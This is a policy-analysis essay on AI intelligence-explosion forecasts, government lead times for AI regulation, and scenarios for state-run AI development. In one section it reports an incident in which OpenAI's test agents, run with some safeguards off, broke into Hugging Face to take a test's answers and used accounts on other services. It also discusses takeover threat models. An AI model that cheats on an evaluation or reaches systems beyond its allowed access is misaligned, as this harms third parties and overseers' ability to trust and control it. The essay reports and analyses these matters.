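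METR's assessment of Anthropic bears on the loop more directly because it tries to separate the causes. METR estimated the pace at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which outsiders would most need to judge whether the loop will continue. The assessment also uses Anthropic's internal index of ability, which nobody outside the company can recalculate.

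An acceleration can also come from a single change of method and then level off. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index of benchmarks began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. That acceleration didn't require AIs that could do research. The 2026 acceleration could be another of this kind, though METR's estimate of AI's share makes this less likely.

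Data from inside the companies favour the sceptics somewhat more. In October OpenAI's agents succeeded on 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. They managed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. People still do or repair what the agents can't, and as agents take over the rest, those remaining tasks will increasingly determine how fast the research goes. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than influential forecasts predict, and that the gap is widening. This is good reason to distrust forecasts that extrapolate from benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence that much time is left, since the agents' success rate on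 the four-to-eight-hour tasks still nearly tripled in seven months.

### Forecasts of different events

Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and used to head safety work at the US government's CAISI, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to the transcript he and Wiblin published, he began by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In a takeover, as he defines it, AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen fighting the US military. He has no quantitative model and calls any number a subjective opinion. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if developers built AI as fast as they could, but he hopes it is much lower because they probably won't go that fast.

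His reasons for expecting this soon come mostly from the second lecture. He argued that AI made more progress in mathematics in October than in the previous decade, and that machine learning is a lot like mathematics. Machine learning is messier and more limited by computing power, but AI companies are putting far more money and attention into automating it, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He also cited a benchmark of freelance jobs that take about ten hours, on which AI's success rate rose from under 2% to about 40% in a year. He now puts the chance of sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from a half two months earlier, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), though he has low confidence in the data behind this estimate.

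Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He thinks AI research resembles the mathematics AI is already good at, because a tireless system can find many easy results that people have missed. He does not think today's systems can do every office job, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he repeats his long-held view that they are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

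Christiano, Patel and Pachocki all rely on the comparison with mathematics, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent arguments would be. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that a computer can check a proof almost at once, whereas a new training method may need an expensive experiment before anyone knows whether it works. Pachocki acknowledges this and replies that simple insights in deep learning have also gone unnoticed for years. If many such insights remain undiscovered, a burst of progress is plausible even with little spare computing power, but it could end when they run out.

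Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but full automation is a much more demanding milestone than automated AI research, so his forecast is closer to Patel's than that date suggests. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Someone who expects that much by 2027 can reasonably think the last physical jobs will take another decade or more to automate, and still worry about an intelligence explosion in 2028.

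| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | "High risk" within three years |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | The same event | More than 50% before 2029 |
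| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

One person's forecasts can look inconsistent because they are about different events. In September Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, according to Infobae. In November Patel summarised Christiano's view as a one in three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, as Mowshowitz recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). The numbers differ partly because Christiano changed his mind, but also because a system that could overthrow a government might not try. Geoffrey Hinton's warning that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, reported by Common Dreams, is about how long legislation could still help.

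The choice between institutional and technical work depends on when the explosion starts, which is before most of the milestones in the table, so someone who plans around 2040 because that is Erdil's median has misread him.

### From a forecast to a chance of finishing in time

The chance of finishing in time is the probability that an effort takes effect before the intelligence explosion makes it useless. The simplest way to estimate this is to assume that the explosion is equally likely to start in any year, given that it hasn't started yet. If the median wait is *m* years, the chance that the explosion hasn't started halves every *m* years. An effort with a lead time of *L* years therefore finishes in time with probability 2^(−*L*/*m*).

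| Median wait | One-year effort | Three-year effort | Five-year effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 67% | 30% | 13% |
| 3 years | 79% | 50% | 31% |
| 6.5 years | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 13 years | 95% | 85% | 77% |

A median of 1.7 years corresponds to a one in three chance within a year, which Patel attributes to Christiano. A median of three years roughly matches the time left until 2030. This is a generous reading of Patel's forecast, because the explosion would have to start earlier to produce the result he expects by then. A median of thirteen years matches the wait until 2040, the date Erdil gives. Erdil's 20% chance before 2029 is for the explosion itself and, at a constant risk, implies a median of only about six and a half years. Using his 2040 date instead would raise the apparent chance of success for a five-year effort from 59% to 77%.

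The table also shows that forecasts matter less for shorter efforts. Moving from a 13-year median to a three-year one lowers the chance of finishing in time by 16 percentage points for a one-year effort and by 46 for a five-year effort. People who disagree about dates can therefore still agree to fund a one-year effort.

Assuming a constant risk is convenient but probably wrong. If AI systems are steadily getting better at research, the risk should rise from year to year. Suppose the median is still three years, but the yearly risk rises in proportion to the time that has passed. A one-year effort then has a 93% chance of finishing in time instead of 79%, and a five-year effort has a 15% chance instead of 31%.

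Some forecasts instead put much of the risk at the beginning. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. From 2027 onwards, these numbers fit a nearly constant risk, with a half-life of 11 or 12 years. At that rate, the first 25% would have taken about five years to build up, but 2027 was much closer than that when Alexander made the forecast. He sees a concentrated danger while the current trend lasts, followed by a long period of lower risk if it breaks. On such a forecast, the formula is too optimistic about efforts due to finish in the next couple of years.

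Averages also hide disagreement about how the world works. A donor torn between Christiano's view and the sceptics' might settle on a median date between the two, which hardly anyone believes. For that donor, a three-year effort would probably finish either too late or with plenty of time to spare. The donor should learn which as 2027 goes on, so it makes sense to recalculate every few months rather than commit to one number. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

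Work finished before the explosion can still fail. A law may be badly written, or an alignment method may not work.

### Time before the explosion and time during it

The formula covers only the wait before an explosion. Whether anyone can still respond once it has begun depends on how long it lasts, and the feedback model suggests that they would have trouble even recognising it. Suppose again that the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. The second takes about 4.2 months if *r* is 2 and 5.3 months if *r* is 1.2. An official with noisy data, much of it secret, could hardly tell these apart. Yet by the twentieth month, software would be about 16 times as efficient as at the start if *r* is 1.2, and close to whatever physical limit exists if *r* is 2.

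An institution that waits for clear proof before asking for new powers would therefore ask after most of the change had happened. If it then needs another year to get them, the systems it meant to regulate will be several generations old. Legislators can avoid this by granting the powers in advance and leaving only the decision to use them for later. A regulator that already has legal authority to inspect a company, and staff who can understand what they find, might act within days.

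The power to demand information has to come first, because the best evidence of an explosion would be inside the companies. OpenAI itself argues that the law should require AI labs to track and publicly report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Eth and Davidson also recommend monitoring for early signs and putting robust technical safeguards in place before companies automate AI research.

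A power to halt development is harder to use well. Christiano worries that slowing down in the middle of an intelligence explosion would have serious drawbacks because the companies' security is too weak. If a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, he thinks there is a good chance that the system, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen. A government that wants the option of a halt would therefore first have to get the companies to improve their security, which would also take time.

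Preparing early also means writing rules for systems that nobody has seen, so legislators could easily choose the wrong trigger. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, but a rule that used the loss alone would have missed most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A broader law that let a regulator decide when to act would avoid that mistake, but it would give officials more discretion than many parliaments would like.

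## Estimating how fast a government can be moved to act

The US government moved faster in 2026 than its reputation suggests, but the quick result was an accord, not a law. Six technology executives signed it at the White House nine weeks after employees of the leading AI companies asked Washington for ways to pace AI. Laws on frontier AI have taken from one year to more than five. Which of these lead times applies depends on what someone wants from the government.

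### From a break-in to a deadline

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for AI developers, announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in and reached some internal datasets and several credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well several models could hack, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, with some of the usual safeguards switched off (OpenAI, 2026). The models broke into Hugging Face to take the answers to the test from its database. Security staff at both companies noticed the activity. By 28 July OpenAI had found that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. The damage was small, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called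 the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

The *Pacing the Frontier* statement came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Published counts of its signatories differ because people were still adding their names. The count was 1,134 on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). On 29 July, a copy of the statement listed 1,171 people, while Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gave 1,224. Mowshowitz also quoted a breakdown from the first evening of 546 names from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or roughly 10%, 3% and 2% of their staff, going by LinkedIn.

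The signatories agreed on less than one might infer from these numbers. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

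Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had also signed, and on 12 September he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned group of agents would do. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the weak models of the time, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

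His plan had three steps. First, every frontier company would give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic committed to at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Altman and Elon Musk both agreed publicly within hours (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*), and Altman promised to take the first step as well.

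The White House accord followed on 29 September. Donald Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI. The one-page text describes four layers of control, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out in the most detail:

- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release.
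- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

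On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend the federal government's role in regulating AI, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). If the 120 days began with the announcement, the recommendations are due around 1 February 2027. The task force met the six companies on 3 December, and that evening the White House published the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January each is to have minimum standards for those controls.

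| Event | Date | Days since the previous event | Days since the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | 28 July 2026 | | 0 |
| Amodei's essay | 12 September | 46 | 46 |
| White House accord | 29 September | 17 | 63 |
| Publication of deadlines | 3 December | 65 | 128 |
| First deadline | 31 December | 28 | 156 |
| Second deadline | 31 January 2027 | 31 | 187 |

### What the signatories asked for and what they got

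The employees had asked for international tools for pacing. The accord involves no other country, sets no limit on speed and does not mention building tools to set one. A company could comply fully and still automate its research as fast as its computing power allowed.

The accord is still useful because it covers models during training, when outsiders know least about them, and gives a company's board a reason to ask questions. But the December deadlines came with no power to check compliance or pursue enforcement, so nothing in particular happens if a company misses one. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the material released by early October that gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord. Later that month, Scott Kupor, one of the task force's vice chairs, said the government would not "just sit around and wait" for companies to vouch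 for themselves. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that officials could check compliance and pursue enforcement.

Their wording is also soft. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by 31 January. They must hire an auditor by the end of December, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The 156 days therefore cover only the hiring of an auditor, and nobody yet knows how long it takes to get a completed audit. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to let in outside evaluators more than two weeks before the accord, so this part of the accord probably changes more at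 the other four companies.

The administration's record readily explains why the international part is missing. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally, according to Transformer's *The UN can take on AI without Trump*. Fourteen months later he was present when the task force agreed the deadlines. Kupor has argued that if America slowed down, its adversaries would carry on. The administration quickly gave the companies' employees the kind of measure it already found acceptable.

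### Whether the statement caused the accord

The same events could have produced both the statement and the accord that followed 63 days later, so the accord may not have been a response to the statement. Pressure had been building since 7 April, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. According to Axios, this prompted the administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause development, and later that month Amodei asked for mandatory testing (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). All of this happened before the Hugging Face incident.

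Private talks with the government probably also influenced the public statement. Altman told reporters on 29 July that he had already discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped to word the statement. Several later events might each have been enough to bring the executives to Washington: Amodei's essay, the resignations of two Anthropic researchers, more reports of agents breaking into outside systems, and Trump's announcement in September that he was planning a task force.

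The administration was also hearing quite different advice. In the week of the statement, Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support from companies including Google, Meta and OpenAI for a letter favouring open models, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for spreading powerful AI widely, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI all later signed the accord. Any text that both Huang and Amodei would sign was unlikely to limit the pace of AI development.

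The accord doesn't mention pacing, which suggests the statement was not decisive. Its use of outside auditors is closer to the first step of Amodei's plan, which he published only 17 days earlier. The statement may well have helped indirectly, by showing that the worry was not limited to Anthropic. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta had signed it, so the White House could hardly dismiss it as one company's marketing. We can't tell from a single case how much that helped.

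Earlier appeals offer a rough comparison. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. No company paused, but 121 days later seven of them announced voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Biden followed up in October 2023 with an executive order that made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The US government adopted neither of two proposals made later that year. In September, Nobel laureates and former heads of state asked for global red lines on AI, and in October a letter whose signatories ranged from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice asked for a prohibition on superintelligence.

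Two of these four appeals came a few months before a voluntary deal with the companies, and none obtained what it asked for. The sample is tiny and includes only appeals famous enough to remember. But it suggests that when worry about AI is high, a White House tends to invite the companies in and publish their promises. A campaigner who wants promises can plan on a lead time of a few months. Relying on them is risky, though, because a president can drop in a day whatever never went through Congress, as happened with Biden's order.

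### How long laws take

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. The laws passed so far have moved a little faster than that comparison suggests, though their speed varies widely. The last column of the table applies the constant-risk formula, assuming a median wait of three years before an intelligence explosion.

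| Measure | Starting point | In effect | Lead time | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Employees' statement, July 2026 | First deadline, December 2026 | 5 months | 91% |
| California's SB 53 | Bill, January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | 79% |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bill, March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | 65% |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signature, July 2026 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | 5 months from signature | Not comparable |
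| Montreal Protocol | Formal talks, December 1986 | January 1989 | 25 months | 62% |
| EU AI Act, enforcement on frontier models | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months | 30% |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk uses | Proposal, April 2021 | December 2027, after a delay | 6 years 7 months | 22% |

The twelve-month figure makes California look faster than it was, because SB 53 was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt. He introduced his first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Newsom then asked a group of experts for a report, and Wiener used their recommendations to add the main transparency rules to SB 53 in July 2025. Counted from SB 1047, the lead time is 23 months and the chance of finishing in time falls to 64%. SB 53 is also much less demanding. It leaves out SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut their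 models down, and instead requires them to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

New York legislators passed the RAISE Act about three months after its introduction. Governor Kathy Hochul took another six months to negotiate changes and sign it, and the companies then got a year to prepare, so more than half the lead time came after the political argument was over. A group that wanted a faster law might do better to bargain over the starting date than to hurry the vote. Of the three states, Illinois has the strongest requirement, an annual independent audit, which also takes the longest to come into force after signature.

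The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT was released, so legislators had to write rules for general-purpose models in the middle of negotiations. The act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for those models began a year later and the power to enforce them a year after that. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Parts of a law can therefore be delayed even after it has passed, and a law that is in force may not yet be enforceable.

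The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the usual example of a fast treaty, but it took effect more than fourteen years after chemists first gave the warning in 1974. Governments agreed a framework convention in Vienna in March 1985, two months before British scientists published the discovery of the ozone hole. They signed the protocol nine months after formal talks on it opened, and it took effect 15 months later. The problem was also easier than AI in one important respect, because manufacturers could hope to sell substitutes for the banned chemicals, while nobody has a substitute to sell to companies that want AI systems to do research for the price of electricity.

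The table is biased because it includes only measures that were adopted; a failed bill has no lead time to record. Many bills do fail, and in October Trump was still ruling out any federal regulation of AI, according to El Cronista. The percentages in the last column are the chance that a measure arrives in time if it is adopted at all. If a bill like SB 53 had a one in four chance of passing, the 79% would fall to about 20%. The one in four is only an illustration, but a campaigner has to estimate the chance of passing, and it will often matter more than the date of the intelligence explosion.

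Amodei's own experience suggests that the number may be low for strong federal laws. On 30 November, in a sequel to his essay, he proposed letting the government block unsafe models. He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) recounts. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Some critics thought he wanted too little. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence outright, answered that blog posts are nice but laws are better. Amodei can get a meeting with anyone in Washington, so more access would probably not have helped him much, yet six months after he first asked for mandatory testing, no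 federal law requires it.

### Commitment and enforcement

Unlike the accord, the state laws have penalties, but they are small. California and New York can each fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus pointed to a valuation above $2 trillion, so the largest such fine would be about one two-millionth of the company's value. Publicity, lawsuits and the fear of stricter laws probably deter developers more than the fine does.

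Enforcement also takes staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which CAISI, the American testing body, would have to evaluate every frontier model before its release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The rule would therefore work only to the extent that CAISI had the people and tools to evaluate new models on time. Since developers would be using AI to speed up their own work, an agency with a fixed staff would fall further behind each year. A campaign for such a law would achieve little if it neglected the agency's budget.

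How to read a lead time therefore depends on the kind of rule. A rule about publishing documents starts to work close to the date in the statute, because journalists and competitors can see at once whether a company has published. If a rule requires testing or audits, the agency may need another year or two to hire people who can do the work. A limit on automated research would be harder still, because it depends on measurements inside the companies that no regulator can make today. Its lead time includes the time needed to invent them.

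### What small groups have achieved

ControlAI, which has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in four countries, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. On 8 September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel, with support from several parties, introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek an international ban. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, calls it the first such bill in the world. He also reports that more than 70 parliamentarians publicly asked the prime minister to adopt it. In America, ControlAI has shared a draft with congressional offices of both parties. Miotti mentions the bill that Sanders and Casar announced, but doesn't claim that ControlAI wrote it.

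For a nonprofit with no money to give to candidates, this is an impressive amount of attention. But Miotti doesn't say what the campaign cost or how many meetings it took to gain each supporter, so a donor cannot work out the cost per supporter or per law. If all 70 supporters sit at Westminster, they make up only about one in twenty members of the two Houses. A bill from an individual MP seldom becomes law unless ministers find time for it, and Burnham has so far chosen a Cabinet committee, money for testing and a proposed G20 compact rather than a ban.

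It is also hard to tell how many of the 70 the briefings persuaded. They spoke up three days after Jacob Coxon, an engineer, resigned from Anthropic with the warning that people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Some of them might have signed a similar letter without meeting ControlAI. Lawmakers who agree to a briefing are also more likely to be worried already. A fair test would compare lawmakers ControlAI had briefed with similar ones it had not yet reached. Because ControlAI meets lawmakers one at a time, it could run such a test at little expense.

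Other small groups chose narrower targets. *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, in The Business Times, reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported *Pacing the Frontier*. They organised people whose endorsement already mattered. Encode was also one of the three sponsors of SB 53, which in California means they helped to draft the bill and campaigned for it. This is the best evidence in this section that a small organisation can help to produce binding law in a year or two. However, an earlier bill failed first, and the law that passed was modest and covered a single, unusually important state.

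A ten-person organisation can therefore reasonably hope to get a bill introduced or a statement signed within a year, and to help pass a state law within two. There is no record so far of a small group obtaining a national limit on frontier AI.

### Preparing before an incident

In each of the fast cases, somebody had done the slow part of the work beforehand. The British parliamentarians could call for a specific bill within three days of Coxon's warning because Sobel had introduced one that same week. California had a vetoed bill and an expert report to draw on, and the ozone negotiators had the Vienna convention. Mowshowitz, commenting on the employees' statement, expects that governments that have not prepared for pacing will either fail to coordinate or use much worse methods.

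The events of 2026 support part of this. When Trump wanted something to sign in September, outside evaluators and internal controls were available because companies had been using or discussing them for years. There were no tools ready for pacing AI development, so the employees' request could have led to a research programme at best.

But other options were ready in September, and the administration passed them over. Amodei had published a framework for mandatory testing in June, and ControlAI's draft bill was circulating in Congress. Both would have meant regulating the companies, which Trump opposed. He instead praised what he called "tremendous self-policing." Preparation seems to give a government more options for acting quickly, but its choice among them depends on what its leaders already believe. An alarmed government may also adopt plans that nobody in AI safety prepared, such as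 running AI development itself.

A less ambitious draft may therefore be more useful. Over the summer, an organisation that thought the accord too weak could have written a version that kept the same four layers but added a deadline for auditors to report and a requirement to publish the results. An administration committed to self-policing might have accepted that. This is uncertain, but such a text takes two people a few weeks to write, and the group could keep a stronger draft ready for a different government. The task force's recommendations, due around February, offer another such chance, since Kupor has already said he wants some way of checking what companies report.

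Waiting for an incident also adds to the lead time. Suppose an event large enough to move a government comes about once every six months, which is less often than in 2026. A group with its text ready then waits six months on average. If the government takes another five months to act, as it did in 2026, the total is 11 months. With a median of three years before an explosion, the chance of finishing in time is about 81%. If the group instead needs a law that takes as long as the RAISE Act did, the total is 28 months and the chance falls to about 58%. The risk of waiting is that one of the incidents could be the catastrophe the group was preparing to prevent.

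## Judging what follows when a state runs AI development

People who try to influence a government on AI usually want it to restrain the companies. But a government that becomes convinced AI matters may instead decide to build it, or to take control of the companies that do. Arguing for restraint can lead to a state project because the cases for both share the premise that advanced AI will be extraordinarily powerful. A defence minister who accepts that a superintelligence could overpower any army has reason to want one as a weapon as well as to fear it.

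The minister's next step depends largely on what rival countries seem to be doing. Anyone who thinks China will build the same thing anyway is likely to see restraint as surrender. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology and defence companies have promoted that belief about China for years. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win "the AI War". Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, called it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

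Safety groups face the same temptation. Officials will probably listen sooner to a warning that China might steal American models than to a warning that nobody can control those models, but the warning about China also strengthens the case for a faster and more secretive American programme. Transformer's evidence is about companies that wanted contracts or lighter regulation, so it doesn't show that safety campaigners have had this effect, but they should still allow for the possibility. If a campaign raises the chance of effective restraint by two percentage points and the chance of a reckless national project by one, it does good on balance only if the project's harm would be less than twice the restraint's benefit.

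### MIRI's four scenarios

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's Technical Governance Team describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rates the risks of each. One of these risks is "lock-in," in which harmful conditions, such as a worldwide dictatorship, become permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
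| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The off switch is the equipment, law and institutions that governments would need to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. A halt would mean using the switch, perhaps for decades. The team thinks the political will for a halt is missing, and asks governments to build the switch now so that they have the option. Governments might never manage to build it, because AI will bring large economic and military benefits before development has to stop, and because inspectors may struggle to tell dangerous uses of computing power from ordinary ones. A government could also abuse the switch, and a halt would only delay the danger.

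The US national project starts modestly. The government helps companies protect their models from theft and restricts exports. It then becomes heavily involved in development, aims for superintelligence by automating AI research, and uses the result to stop every competing project. That requires the United States to do five difficult things:

- keep a substantial lead;
- avoid sabotage or escalation by its rivals;
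- prevent the technology from spreading;
- keep control of its AI during an intelligence explosion;
- turn technical superiority into stable control over other countries.

As an illustration, if each of the five had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 17%. They are surely related, but the example shows how demanding the plan is. Even complete success would leave one government with power over everyone else, which is why the team rates the risk of lock-in as high.

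Light regulation is the scenario closest to the present. Under light regulation, companies race each other, foreign governments steal their models, and some developers release powerful systems that terrorists can download. The team doesn't expect this to last, because it cannot imagine governments leaving such important military technology to private companies. If the state is going to step in anyway, an adviser can affect only when and on what terms, and bears less of the blame for a national project. A year and a half after the paper, however, the main US federal policy on frontier AI is still a voluntary accord.

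The ratings come from people who think AI will probably cause human extinction by default, so readers who doubt this will find the halt less attractive. The table also makes the halt look better by rating it as if governments had achieved it and listing the difficulty of getting there separately. A campaign for a halt could fail and leave several governments newly alert to AI's power with no agreement between them, which could lead to an arms race. Conversely, the team notes that leaders of a national project might recognise the danger and switch to a halt.

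### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The fourth scenario draws on *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Wang had taken out the advertisement less than two months earlier. If one state came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would have good reason to disable the project before it was finished. Every state knows this, so none makes an open bid for dominance. The arrangement is stable only if rivals can detect a bid in time and stop it, and if the state making the bid believes they would. The three oppose a Manhattan Project for AI because its supporters assume that China would let it succeed.

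AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends deterrence on the ground that no powerful state would rely on a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully. This argument is more persuasive as a prediction than as a plan, because governments may well threaten each other's AI projects whether or not anyone designs a regime around those threats.

The most serious difficulty is seeing what a rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that a state could miss the advance that lets its rival pull ahead, or mistake normal activity for such an advance and sabotage a project that posed no threat. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could give only a wide range for how much progress had sped up, and a foreign intelligence agency would normally know less.

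A government takeover of AI development would make the problem worse. MIRI's team observes that this kind of deterrence needs security good enough to keep models away from terrorists but poor enough for rival states to see in and interfere. A national project would try to keep rival states out too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very hard to sabotage, only the threat of a military strike would remain, and that this would be dangerously unstable. Deterrence would then be least reliable against a national project, where it is needed most. The same paper expects deterrence to slow AI development only temporarily, though a delay could still help anyone who needs another two years.

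A halt would also depend partly on force. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that Yudkowsky, in a 2023 *TIME* article, wanted the countries in an agreement to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. But a treaty can set out in advance what every country may and may not do, whereas states that only threaten each other have to guess the limits.

### What happened to Leó Szilárd

The physicist Leó Szilárd foresaw a dangerous technology years ahead, tried to keep it secret, and then took it to a government. Katja Grace studied his case for MIRI to see whether it held lessons for AI, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives her conclusions. Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and patented it secretly the next year. Grace could not tell whether he meant the patent to hide the idea or to interest the military, but it did neither.

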